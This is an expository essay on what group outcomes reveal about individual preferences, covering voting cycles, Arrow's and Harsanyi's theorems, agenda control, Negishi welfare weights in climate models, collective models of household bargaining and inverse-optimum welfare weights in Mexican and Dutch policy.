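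Kirman also points out that a representative built before a policy change may not fit afterwards if the policy affects only some people. His example is a rule on how much investors must put down when they borrow to buy shares. The rule constrains only some investors, just as Tom's departure affects only one side of the compromise. Kirman concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". That seems too strong for the thermostat, where the fiction correctly predicts every choice the pair makes together, but it is a fair warning about using the fiction to judge welfare.

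### A room that never settles

Suppose a third flatmate, Lena, moves in, and the three disagree about which piece of furniture should stand by the window. Mira ranks the sofa first, then the desk, then the table. Tom ranks the desk first, then the table, then the sofa. Lena ranks the table first, then the sofa, then the desk.

Mira and Lena prefer the sofa to the desk, Mira and Tom prefer the desk to the table, and Tom and Lena prefer the table to the sofa. The majority preference therefore runs in a circle, although each person's ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

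If any two of the three flatmates can move the furniture when they agree, they never settle on a layout. Tom and Lena replace the sofa with the table, Mira and Tom replace the table with the desk, and Mira and Lena bring back the sofa. A visitor sees only the last pair's choice. If she finds the sofa by the window, she may conclude that the household likes it best, but Tom and Lena would both rather have the table there. Voting in rounds doesn't help, because the option added last always wins. If they first vote between the sofa and the desk, the sofa wins and then loses to the table. If they first vote between the desk and the table, the desk wins and then loses to the sofa.

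If the visitor knew the rules and the previous layout, she could infer that two people preferred the sofa to the desk when a sofa replaced the desk. She couldn't infer this from the final layout alone.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be a poor method. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method does better at turning individual rankings into a group ranking, and set five conditions:

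- The method accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. So a program designed to compute "the household's ranking" for any household, from its members' rankings alone, must break at least one of them, and its users ought to know which.

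The theorem is less relevant to inferring preferences from outcomes than its reputation suggests. It is about deriving a group ranking from known individual rankings, while the visitor sees the furniture and wants to learn about the people. The theorem doesn't rule that out. It is also consistent with some groups having a ranking, as a group whose members all agree plainly does. The result depends on limited information, because Arrow allowed only rankings and thought it meaningless to compare how strongly different people feel. The last condition is the most disputed. It would require the group's ranking of Gore and Bush in the 2000 American presidential election to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was on the same ballot.

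Group decisions that always match one person's preferences don't prove that the person has power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a man with no opinions of his own who adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always form the majority, so the group's decisions always match his preferences. That makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he influences nobody. Similarly, if the state of a city always suits one resident, she may control it, or she may have come to like it as it is.

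### Steering a majority

Majority cycles get worse when people decide several things at once. Suppose the flatmates set the temperature and the hour when music must stop in a single vote. Each prefers proposals closer to their own ideal, measured by straight-line distance, with one degree counting as much as one hour. Mira wants 18 degrees and quiet from 9 p.m., Tom wants 24 degrees and quiet from 9 p.m., and Lena wants 21 degrees and music until 2 a.m. They start at 21 degrees and 11 p.m., and someone else decides what they vote on.

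| Vote | Arrangement in force | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 degrees, 11 p.m. | 21 degrees, 7.30 p.m. | Mira, Tom |
| 2 | 21 degrees, 7.30 p.m. | 16 degrees, 11 p.m. | Mira, Lena |
| 3 | 16 degrees, 11 p.m. | 26 degrees, 4 a.m. | Tom, Lena |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one. The flat ends up hot and loud until four in the morning, and all three flatmates prefer the original arrangement.

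McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along more than one dimension, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, including options that everyone likes less than some alternative. The outcome may therefore reflect who chose the proposals more than what the voters wanted.

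It would be a mistake to conclude that real majorities wander about like this. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what the person who sets the agenda needs. She must know everyone's preferences, and the voters must support whatever is slightly better at each step without looking ahead. She must also control the order of votes. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally put the status quo, the arrangement that stays in force unless someone succeeds in changing it, into the last vote. Under that rule the final proposal has to beat the status quo, and in the flat it would lose unanimously. (Rules that demand more than a simple majority restrain cycles too, but they also protect whatever is already in place.)

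Feld and his co-authors also show that majorities are easier to lead towards the centre than away from it. They draw every line that has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and then the smallest circle that touches all of these lines, which political scientists call the yolk. The smaller the yolk, the more votes it takes to move outward, and the more erratic the sequence of proposals has to be. Feld and his co-authors expect realistic votes to end near the centre. An observer can therefore infer little from a central outcome, since many different agendas could have produced it, but has reason to find out who set the agenda when the outcome is far from the centre.

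### The median voter

Cycles disappear in an important special case. Suppose the options lie along a single line, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm, so the majority ranking puts warm first.

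If Mira, Tom and Lena vote on the temperature alone, their ideals of 18, 24 and 21 make Lena the median voter, and the thermostat reads 21. An observer using the single-person method would infer a person whose ideal is 21 degrees, which is true of Lena. But the reading contains almost no information about the other two. If Tom's ideal were 30 degrees instead of 24, the vote would still give 21, while a plain average of the three ideals would rise from 21 to 23. An observer therefore has to know how the flatmates make decisions to interpret the reading.

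This works even when people disagree, as long as they disagree along the same line. According to the encyclopedia, there is some evidence that discussion brings people's rankings closer to this shape even when they still prefer different options. The flatmates' current rankings don't have this shape, because however one arranges the sofa, desk and table along a line, one flatmate ranks the middle option last.

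### What totals conceal

Markets raise a similar difficulty without any voting. The shopper in the earlier example made purchases of apples and loaves that contradicted each other once the prices had swapped. Two people who each spend $5 a week could have bought the same totals between them.

| | Apples $1, loaves $2 | Apples $2, loaves $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | 2 apples, 1½ loaves | 2½ apples |
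| Tom | 2½ loaves | 1½ apples, 2 loaves |
| Together | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 2 loaves |

Mira's first basket would cost her $5.50 in the second week, so giving it up doesn't contradict her earlier choice. Tom's second basket would have cost him $5.50 in the first week. Each person's choices are consistent, and only their joint shopping list looks irrational.

Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, investigated how far such distortions can go. Excess demand is what people want to buy at given prices minus what they already own. Economic theory quite tightly restricts how a single consumer's excess demand can respond to prices. Sonnenschein suspected that almost none of these restrictions survive when consumers' demands are added together, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved him right. Kirman summarises the three properties that survive. Total excess demand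 changes without jumps as prices change, it depends only on relative prices, and its total value is zero because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. The last property is called Walras's law, and Mantel (1975), in *Implications of Microeconomic Theory for Community Excess Demand Functions*, surveys the evidence that it is the only significant one. Debreu showed that any pattern with these properties could be produced by some population of well-behaved consumers, at least as long as no price comes too close to zero.

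So a record of a market's total demand at various prices can't show whether the people in that market were rational, let alone what each of them wanted. Arrow concluded that economists can infer very little if people differ in unspecified ways.

Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002), in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, call this view too pessimistic. If an observer knows what each person owned at the start and sees how market prices change when those holdings change, she can in most cases recover every individual's preferences without seeing what anybody bought. Their proof requires that people's spending patterns vary sufficiently with income, and it fails if everyone always divides their money in the same proportions at given prices. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, had already derived conditions that prices, individual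 incomes and total supplies must satisfy if people are trading rationally. But Chiappori and colleagues show that no testable restrictions remain if the observer knows only the total holdings and there are at least as many people as goods.

So the loss comes from the observer not knowing who had what, not simply from there being many people. Knowing which weeks Tom was away would similarly help someone reading the thermostat.

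### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the most influential argument for treating a group as one agent. His theorem of 1955 assumes that each member ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes, and does so coherently. If Mira is indifferent between the desk by the window and an even chance of the sofa or the table, her utility for the desk lies halfway between the other two, so the gaps between her numbers now mean something. Harsanyi assumes that the group ranks gambles coherently too, and that it follows its members whenever they all agree. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

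U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's because Harsanyi uses information about strength of preference that Arrow excluded, and he asks only what a coherent group would look like, given the preferences its members actually have. The flatmates who keep moving the furniture are not coherent in his sense, so his theorem doesn't cover them.

The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. Multiplying all of Mira's utility numbers by three changes nothing she would do, but her weight must then be a third as large for the sum to give the same decisions. A large weight might mean that she has power, that the group thinks she deserves more, or only that someone chose a scale that makes her utility numbers small. Saying that an observed decision maximises a weighted sum of everybody's utility therefore explains very little unless we also know where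 the weights came from.

### Market weights and the price of carbon

The economist Takashi Negishi worked out the weights for a competitive market. Stanton (2010) explains his result in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*. A market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is how much another dollar would add to their utility. Another dollar adds less for the rich, so they get larger weights. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, as is commonly assumed, marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption, so the weight is proportional to consumption. A person who consumes $50,000 a year then counts ten times as much as one who consumes $5,000.

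One can therefore describe a market's outcome as the choice of a single benevolent planner who weights people's welfare in proportion to their wealth. The weights reflect who owned what before trading began, so citing them as evidence that society wanted the rich to have more would be circular. Alan Manne, who built one of the leading climate models, called these weights each region's "dollar voting rights".

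Climate economists applied Negishi's result. Their models divide the world into regions and calculate the emissions cuts over time that maximize total welfare. In a model that counts everyone's welfare equally, a dollar does more good in a poor region than in a rich one, so maximizing welfare means moving income from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes are equal. Many modellers regarded this as politically unrealistic and a distraction. Stanton quotes one team's fear that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

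The remedy was to run the model twice. The first run allows no transfers between regions, and the modellers use it to calculate each region's marginal utility in each period. They then run the model again, using the inverse of those numbers as weights. A dollar now counts the same everywhere, so moving money to poorer regions produces no gain in the model. Stanton objects that the procedure freezes the existing distribution of income, and that few readers of the recommendations know about it. She also finds it inconsistent, because the same models count a dollar as worth more to a poorer generation than to a richer one, which makes spending now for the sake of a wealthier future look less urgent.

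Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, used a model called RICE to measure how the weights affect the results. He kept the ban on transfers but gave everyone equal weight. With a single carbon price for the whole world, the best price for 2025 rose by about 15 percent. When he let rich regions have higher prices than poor ones, total emissions fell by 21 percent compared with the Negishi version. Lang shows that equal weights could in theory raise or lower the price. In RICE they raise it mainly because of Africa, which is the poorest region, suffers the greatest damage from additional emissions and has the fastest-growing population. Africa's preferred price is more than twice that of the United States, and the Negishi weights give its preference the least influence.

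Modellers can reply that they only meant to simulate how markets behave, and that a uniform price cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. Lang accepts the distinction between simulating markets and judging what is best, but observes that anyone who uses such a simulation to give advice must morally justify its weights. RICE is flawed even as a simulation, because it recalculates the weights in every period, which distorts how the regions trade off the present against the future. An AI system that learned "society's preferences" from prices could make the same mistake without anyone having chosen the weights.

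### Does the group itself want anything?

James Buchanan, another economist, thought it was a mistake to look for a group's preferences. In 1954 he objected that Arrow had expected societies to be rational in a way that only individuals can be. He argued that a society has no preferences of its own, so a majority cycle is not a sign that it is confused. He even saw some good in cycles, because they prevent any one majority from making its victory permanent. In the flat, Buchanan would see three people with three rankings, and no ranking that belongs to the group.

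Arrow answered that consistency matters for a different reason, one that doesn't require a group mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in the second edition of his book that a consistent group ranking makes the final choice independent of the path that led to it. The visitor lacked that independence, since the furniture misled her because the result depended on the path. Relaxing the consistency requirement slightly doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must still be consistent but its ties need not be, and Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the only methods left give a veto to each member of some set of people.

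Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the opposite view in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument starts from a puzzle about judgments. Suppose Mira, Tom and Lena sit on the board of their building, and the board will replace the boiler if, and only if, the building can afford a new one and it would cut bills. Mira believes both. Tom believes they can afford it but that it won't cut bills, and Lena believes it would cut bills but that they can't afford it. There is a majority for each of the two conditions, but only Mira favours replacing the boiler. If the board adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself.

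A board that has to justify its decisions to residents must resolve this contradiction. One solution is to vote on the two reasons and accept the conclusion that follows. The board then buys the boiler, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group organised this way can hold beliefs and goals that don't match what most of its members think on the same question. If it also acts on them reliably and corrects its contradictions, they regard it as an agent in its own right. On their account, the board's beliefs still depend entirely on what its members think and do, not on a separate mind, but its belief on one question can depend on the members' views on others.

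## Can preferences be separated from bargaining power?

A visitor who reads Mira and Tom's thermostat can't tell how much the setting reflects their tastes and how much it reflects who gets their way. Economists have the same problem with married couples, because surveys record what a couple buys but seldom who wanted it or who uses it. The answer matters to governments because a benefit meant for children may help them more if it is paid to the mother rather than the father.

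### One utility function or two

The older approach, the unitary model, gives the couple a single utility function. That would be accurate if the partners agreed about everything or one of them decided for both. Pollak (2005), in *Bargaining Power in Marriage*, describes a version by the economist Gary Becker in which one family member, whom Pollak calls the "husband-father-dictator-patriarch", controls the money but cares about the others.

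A couple of this kind pools its income. If the state starts paying $50 a week to the wife instead of the husband, their total income stays the same, so they keep buying the same things.

In 1988 the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a collective model, in which each partner has a utility function of their own. The couple chooses whatever it can afford that maximises

μu₁ + (1 − μ)u₂.

The number μ, between 0 and 1, is the first partner's bargaining weight. It can vary with prices, incomes and anything else that gives one partner more say. Chiappori assumed only that the couple's decision is Pareto efficient, however they reach it. If μ never changes, the weighted sum is a fixed utility function, and the couple behaves like one person.

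Suppose Ruth and Sam spend $100 a week on her clothes, his clothes and their home, which both of them enjoy. Ruth's utility is

½ log(her clothes) + ½ log(home),

and Sam's is

⅕ log(his clothes) + ⅘ log(home).

Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) illustrate their results with utilities of this type in *Supplement to "The Micro Economics of Efficient Group Behavior"*. These utilities are easy to work with because the couple divides its budget in proportion to the weighted numbers in front of the logarithms. With equal weights, a quarter of the money (½ × ½) goes to her clothes.

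| | Ruth's weight is 0.5 | Ruth's weight is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Her clothes | $25 | $35 |
| His clothes | $10 | $6 |
| Home | $65 | $59 |

Neither Ruth's nor Sam's tastes change between the two columns. An observer who took them for one person would conclude that this person had grown fonder of women's clothes and less fond of the home.

### Changing power but not tastes

We can't infer Ruth's weight from the first column alone. She might have a weight of 0.5 and care equally about clothes and the home, or a weight of 0.25 and care only about clothes. Any weight from 0.25 to 0.9 fits the spending if we assume tastes for the couple that match.

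An observer can work it out from both columns together, provided they know that tastes stayed the same. Spending on Ruth's clothes rose to 1.4 times its old level and spending on Sam's fell to 0.6 times, so their weights must have changed by the same factors. Since the two weights add up to 1 both before and after, Ruth's must have gone from 0.5 to 0.7. The observer can then work out her tastes. Her clothes took a quarter of the budget when she had half the weight, so they must account for half of her utility.

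(As with Harsanyi's weights, the starting figure of 0.5 depends on the scale of each person's utility numbers, so we learn that Ruth gained power but not that she and Sam began as equals.)

If tastes might also have changed, the observer again can't separate them from bargaining power. The same two columns would fit a couple whose bargaining weights stayed constant while Ruth's taste for clothes rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and Sam's fell from 0.2 to 0.12. Economists therefore look for distribution factors, which are things that change the partners' power but not their tastes or budget.

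*The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2005) collects examples of factors that might shift bargaining power without changing preferences. One study used divorce law and the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market. Where these favoured women, wives did less paid work and husbands did more. Another examined a South African reform that extended pensions to many black families, and found that the effect on children's health depended on whether a man or a woman received the money. These factors may still be related to preferences. Residents of a state with easier divorce, for instance, may also have different ideas about marriage.

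With two distribution factors, an observer can also test the model. In the example, raising Ruth's weight by 0.2 adds $10 to spending on her clothes and takes $4 from his clothes and $6 from the home. A second factor that acts only through her weight, but half as strongly, must add $5 to her clothes and take $2 from his clothes and $3 from the home. If it raised spending on both partners' clothes, the model would be wrong. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations and Distribution Factors* provides a general test of efficiency that works even when prices never vary.

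### Where power comes from

The collective model gives no guidance on which facts about a couple determine the weights. Many economists fill the gap with a model of bargaining that John Nash devised in 1950. In this model, the couple picks the outcome that makes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible, where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities the partners would have if they failed to agree. A partner who would do well without an agreement gets more from the agreement.

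Pollak argues that many researchers measure bargaining power badly when they use earnings. A husband may earn a lot because he works long hours and does little at home. Working long hours does not improve his prospects if cooperation fails, whereas a high hourly wage does. A wife with no earnings may have considerable power if she could find well-paid work after a divorce.

Economists also disagree about what would happen if a couple failed to agree. Some assume they would divorce, while others assume they would stay together but stop cooperating, which the economist Theodore Bergstrom described as "harsh words and burnt toast". Pollak notes that England and Wales, with some 36 million people in 1911, had fewer than 1,000 divorces a year until the First World War. Few wives there can have won an argument by threatening to leave, and even now such a threat would be an unusual way to settle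 small decisions such as what to have for dinner.

### Testing the two models

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested both models on Canadian household spending surveys by examining how purchases respond to prices. When the price of tea rises, a shopper changes what she buys partly because she is now poorer. Once we adjust for that, theory predicts a symmetry in which a one-dollar rise in the price of tea should change her coffee purchases by exactly as much as a one-dollar rise in the price of coffee changes her tea purchases. The Slutsky matrix is a table of these adjusted responses for every pair of goods.

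A couple's matrix need not be symmetric, because a price change can also shift power from one partner to the other. That shift works through a single number, the bargaining weight, so the matrix must equal a symmetric matrix plus another whose rows are all multiples of one row.

Couples failed the tests of symmetry and income pooling, while people living alone passed the symmetry test. Browning and Chiappori could not reject the collective model's condition for couples, but that condition is looser and so easier to satisfy. The test also relied on a specific formula for household demand, and Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, points out that such a formula may be wrong.

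Other evidence fits the same pattern. Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found in *Income and Outcomes* that in childless Canadian couples, spending on each partner depended on the partners' relative incomes and ages. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017) tested in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* whether Spanish households keep to consistent plans over time. Once they allowed for misreported purchases, single people passed the test but couples still failed, as Jackson and Yariv's result about patience would predict.

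### What a perfect observer could recover

Chiappori and Ekeland asked whether an observer who knows exactly what a couple would buy at any prices, but never sees who uses what, could work out each partner's preferences and bargaining weight. Without further assumptions she could not, because infinitely many combinations of preferences and weights produce the same purchases. She couldn't even tell whether the partners share everything they buy or divide it all between them.

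According to *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009), preferences can generally be separated from bargaining power if, for each member of the group, there is at least one good they do not consume. This assumption is fairly mild. In a couple, it means that each partner has something only they use, as Ruth and Sam have their clothes.

How much the observer can recover depends on whether the partners share the other goods or divide them. If they share them all, the observer can recover both people's preferences and their weights. If they divide them, we can think of the couple as first splitting its income and then letting each partner shop alone. The observer can't determine exactly how much each partner gets, because part of the split depends on the prices of the divided goods in a way that the couple's total purchases don't reveal. Chiappori and Ekeland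 show that this doesn't affect judgments about welfare, because a new tax or benefit that makes Ruth better off under one of the possible splits does so under all of them.

The result holds for smooth preferences of almost any shape, so it is much stronger than the calculation for Ruth and Sam. That calculation worked partly because we knew the utilities were logarithms, and Chiappori and Ekeland consider advice unreliable when it depends on assuming a particular form of utility. But their result assumes an observer who knows far more than any survey can tell her. A real observer has a few years of prices, records with some errors, and many different couples whom she has to treat as if they were alike.

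### The British child benefit

In the late 1970s the British government replaced a tax allowance that mostly went to fathers with a substantial payment to mothers. This was a good natural experiment because families had not chosen the change. Families usually influence how much income each member receives. For example, a wife who takes a job earns more but also needs work clothes, so a link between her earnings and her clothes budget is poor evidence of bargaining power.

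In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) used the government's Family Expenditure Survey to compare spending before and after the reform. They looked at clothing because it is usually obvious whether a garment is for a man, a woman or a child. If couples pooled their income, the reform should have made no difference. Instead, they found strong evidence that families shifted spending from men's clothing towards women's and children's.

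The shift coincided with the reform, but other things were changing in the 1970s too. Hotchkiss (2005), in a paper also called *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, repeated the analysis and added childless couples, who had nothing to gain or lose from the reform. The childless couples also began to spend relatively more on women's clothing. Hotchkiss tried several explanations and could rule out neither bargaining nor income pooling.

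Ward-Batts (2008), in *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, returned to the question with data on individual households and a much wider range of goods. Spending patterns suggested that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense, and childless married couples showed no similar shifts. An earlier version of the paper lists men's tobacco among the goods affected. This helps because a fashion for women's clothes wouldn't explain why fathers spent less on smoking. That version mentioned a gain for children but not for mothers, so the evidence on women's own spending, where the dispute began, is perhaps less secure.

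If the reform did shift spending, it is also evidence about where bargaining power comes from. If mothers would have received the money after a divorce under either system, the reform did not improve their prospects outside marriage, but it could still have strengthened their position within it, as the burnt-toast view would predict.

These studies are good evidence against income pooling, but they reveal less about what each parent wants. Mothers may have cared more than fathers about children's clothes. Or the words "child benefit" may have encouraged whichever parent received the money to spend it on the children.

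### Observing people apart

An observer might avoid these problems by watching each person alone, for example by reading the thermostat in the weeks when Mira or Tom is away. Economists rarely see the same person both single and in a couple, so they often study single people instead, assuming that married women have the same range of preferences as single women, and married men the same as single men.

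Hubner tests that assumption by checking whether a couple's purchases would still make sense as an efficient compromise if the man had a single man's preferences and the woman had a single woman's.

Suppose Apollo's shopping shows that he prefers basket A to basket C, and Athena's shows that she prefers basket B to basket C. A couple with these preferences should never buy C when it could afford A and B together, because he could have A and she could have B, which each would prefer to having all of C.

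One such contradiction proves little, because Zeus may be unlike Apollo. Hubner therefore compares whole populations. With three goods and three periods, single people fall into 64 types according to what their purchases reveal, and couples into 512. That gives about 2.1 million combinations of a couple, a single man and a single woman. The collective model allows 475,136 of them if the partners can have any preferences, but only 2,996 if the partners share the preferences of the two singles. Hubner then checks whether any mixture of those 2,996 could produce the proportions of each type in real surveys.

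| Country | Goods | People in each sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Clothing, food and drink, recreation | 605 couples, 463 singles | p-value of 0.000 |
| Russia | Dairy, bread, meat | 252 to 328 couples, 212 to 308 singles | p-value below 0.05 for 2 of 10 sets of years |
| Spain | Clothing, meals out, non-durable goods | 93 to 154 couples, 4 to 15 singles | p-value below 0.05 for 4 of 10 sets of quarters |

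The p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if single and partnered people had the same range of preferences. Hubner rejects that assumption in all three countries, but the Dutch evidence is by far the strongest. The Russian results are mostly weak. The Spanish sample has just four single people, so its result is not very reliable, and Hubner warns that some types may be missing from it only because so few singles took part.

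When Hubner compared Dutch people of similar age and education, the test still rejected the assumption in four of six groups. The results were less clear for housing, transport and energy, which couples share. Misreporting could also matter, since Aguiar and Kashaev show that errors in the data can make people with consistent preferences fail similar tests.

If the rejection is right, people may change what they want when they become part of a couple, or those who find partners may have had different preferences from the start. Hubner's data can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody in them moves between being single and being in a couple.

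Single people are poor stand-ins for spouses, whether couples were different from the start or living together changed them. Which explanation is right matters if we can observe the same person both alone and in a couple. A month in which Ruth lives without Sam would still reveal what she wants if couples were different from the start, but only what she wants without him if living with him changed her. Even a person whose tastes never change may choose differently when alone, because two people who commute in one car can split the cost of petrol and spend the savings on something else. Any method that infers what people want by observing them in different groups has to account for these possibilities.

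### When couples do not cooperate

In its usual form, the collective model also assumes that each partner cares about their own consumption and perhaps about the other's happiness, but not directly about what the other consumes, such as whether they smoke. The observer must know which goods the couple shares.

Preferences are particularly hard to separate from bargaining power when couples produce something at home, such as their children's welfare. A survey can record the hours and money that parents spend on a child, but not how well the child is doing as a result. Gauthier (2024), in *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children*, explains that economists then can't recover how the parents divide their resources without a further assumption, usually that doubling the time and money would double the child's welfare. Using data on Dutch families, Gauthier estimates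 that doubling them raises children's welfare by about 35 percent.

Above all, the model depends on couples being efficient. Suppose Ruth and Sam now have $50 each, keep separate purses, and each care as much about their home as about their own purchases. If they cooperated, they would each spend $25 on themselves and put the other $50 into the home. But if each decides alone how much to contribute, each counts only their own benefit from the home and relies on the other for the rest. Each ends up spending about $33 on themselves, which leaves about $33 for the home, and both like this outcome less.

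An observer who assumed that Sam and Ruth made efficient decisions, with equal weight on each person's preferences, would wrongly conclude that each of them cares twice as much about their own purchases as about the home. The usual test would not reveal the error, because the couple would appear to pool their income. If the government moved $10 from Sam to Ruth, she would contribute $10 more to the home, he would contribute $10 less, and their spending would not change.

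Some real households seem to waste resources in this way. The economist Christopher Udry found in 1994 that families in rural Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than otherwise similar men's plots. They could presumably have grown more food in total by moving some work and materials to the women's plots, and then shared the extra.

Pollak thinks cooperation is plausible for recurring everyday matters, though even patient couples can settle into habits that suit neither of them. He is more doubtful about large decisions that affect who will have power later. Suppose moving to another city would raise a couple's joint income from $100 to $120, but would improve Sam's prospects so much that he could then insist on 60 percent of it. Ruth's share would fall from $50 to $48, so she refuses. Both would gain if Sam promised her $55, but she couldn't hold him to it once they had moved.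 They stay, and an observer who assumes couples are always efficient concludes that Ruth must dislike the other city.

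## What do tariffs, taxes and welfare programmes reveal about whom they favour?

An observer who wants to know how much Ruth and Sam each count has to assume that they decide efficiently. Economists similarly assume that a government's policy is the best available for some set of welfare weights, and then they solve for the weights. A welfare weight is the relative value that a policy implicitly places on an extra unit of benefit to a given group. Economists call solving for the weights the inverse-optimum method, because ordinary policy analysis starts with the weights and looks for the best policy.

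### Working backwards from a ranking

Suppose a government ranks poor households to decide which of them should receive a cash grant first. Ana's household and Berta's share the same place in the ranking, but a grant would do Ana's household twice as much good. It would add 2 units to the welfare of Ana's household and 1 unit to that of Berta's. If this ranking is the best one for some pair of weights, a grant to either household must be worth the same:

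2 × Ana's weight = 1 × Berta's weight.

So Ana's weight is half of Berta's. Someone who saw only the ranking would have concluded that the government valued the two households equally.

If Ana's household had ranked first, the observer could conclude only that her weight was more than half of Berta's. The government might favour Ana, favour Berta somewhat, or value them equally and send the money where it does the most good. To narrow the range, an observer needs many comparisons between households that would gain different amounts.

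### Indigenous households in Mexico

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, a programme the Mexican government started in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then worth about $20, if they kept up school attendance and visits to the doctor.

The hardest part is usually finding out how much each household gains, but in this case the government had run an experiment. It chose 320 of 506 villages at random to join the programme in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two sets of villages to estimate the programme's effects on different kinds of household. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16 percent and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but it barely changed school attendance. Consumption rose much more in Indigenous households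 than in others.

They also ranked higher. The first column of figures below shows how a household's traits affected its place in the ranking, and the second shows the implied welfare weights after accounting for the estimated gains. The third gives the weights implied by a new formula the government adopted in 2003, and the last gives the median answers of Mexican residents whom Björkegren and colleagues surveyed in 2023. Positive figures mean the trait counts in a household's favour, and a figure of 0.1 means roughly 10 percent more.

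| Trait | Ranking, 1999 | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Higher income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| One more member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

In 1999 indigenous households ranked well above otherwise similar ones, yet their implied weight was about 17 percent lower. Like Ana's household, they gained so much from a grant that weighting everyone equally would have ranked them even higher.

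The negative sign is less secure than the drop from 0.61, because it depends partly on how we measure a gain. Suppose a grant lets two households each spend 100 pesos more, one on top of 500 pesos and the other on top of 1,000. Measured in pesos they gain the same amount, but measured in percentages the poorer household gains twice as much, so its implied weight is only half as large. Björkegren and colleagues used percentages in their main analysis. When they used pesos, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though still much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they used only the list of eligible households and ignored the order. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, a later article for a general audience, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) conclude that there was no implicit favouritism towards indigenous households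 and "some evidence" of slight disfavour, which seems about right.

This analysis also has an identification problem like the one with couples. If officials might care about every trait that affects a household's gain, favouritism alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues therefore needed traits that change a household's gain but not how much officials value that household, and they used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. It is plausible that these details meet that condition, but if officials saw them as signs of need, their concern for need would appear in the estimates as an interest in results.

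### Did anyone choose the weights?

Probably no official wanted indigenous households to count for less. Officials classified households as poor or not poor by their income per person, then used a statistical formula to predict that classification from traits such as housing, occupation and language. Village meetings then reviewed the lists and changed a few cases. The formula was a way of finding poor people, and officials applied it before the experiment could show who would gain most. They may have valued all households equally and not known that indigenous families would benefit so much.

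The implied weights on outcomes support the same conclusion. The programme's documents emphasised children's health and education, but these account for less than 1 percent of its implied value to households. About 45 percent comes from higher consumption, and the rest from receiving the grant at all. This could mean that officials cared little about health and schooling, but a simpler explanation is that they used a formula designed to predict poverty, not gains in school attendance. A government that cared only about schooling should have put richer households first, because their children's attendance improved more.

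Björkegren and colleagues accept that a policymaker with different beliefs about a programme's effects may not hold the values the method implies. They present the method as a kind of audit. An official who learns that the weight on indigenous households is −0.17 can decide whether she agrees and, if not, change the formula. The stated effect of the 2003 revision was to give more priority to older and smaller households. It also moved the weight on indigenous households from negative to positive, close to the figure from the survey, though this was not obviously intended.

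### Dutch parties and the existing tax system

*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) studies the tax and benefit plans of four parties in the 2002 election, from the socialists on the left to the conservative-liberals on the right. Dutch parties send detailed plans to CPB, the country's official economic forecaster, which has published their likely effects before every national election since 1986. These plans can shape what a coalition agrees to do. Parties had already announced 92 percent of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement in their election programmes.

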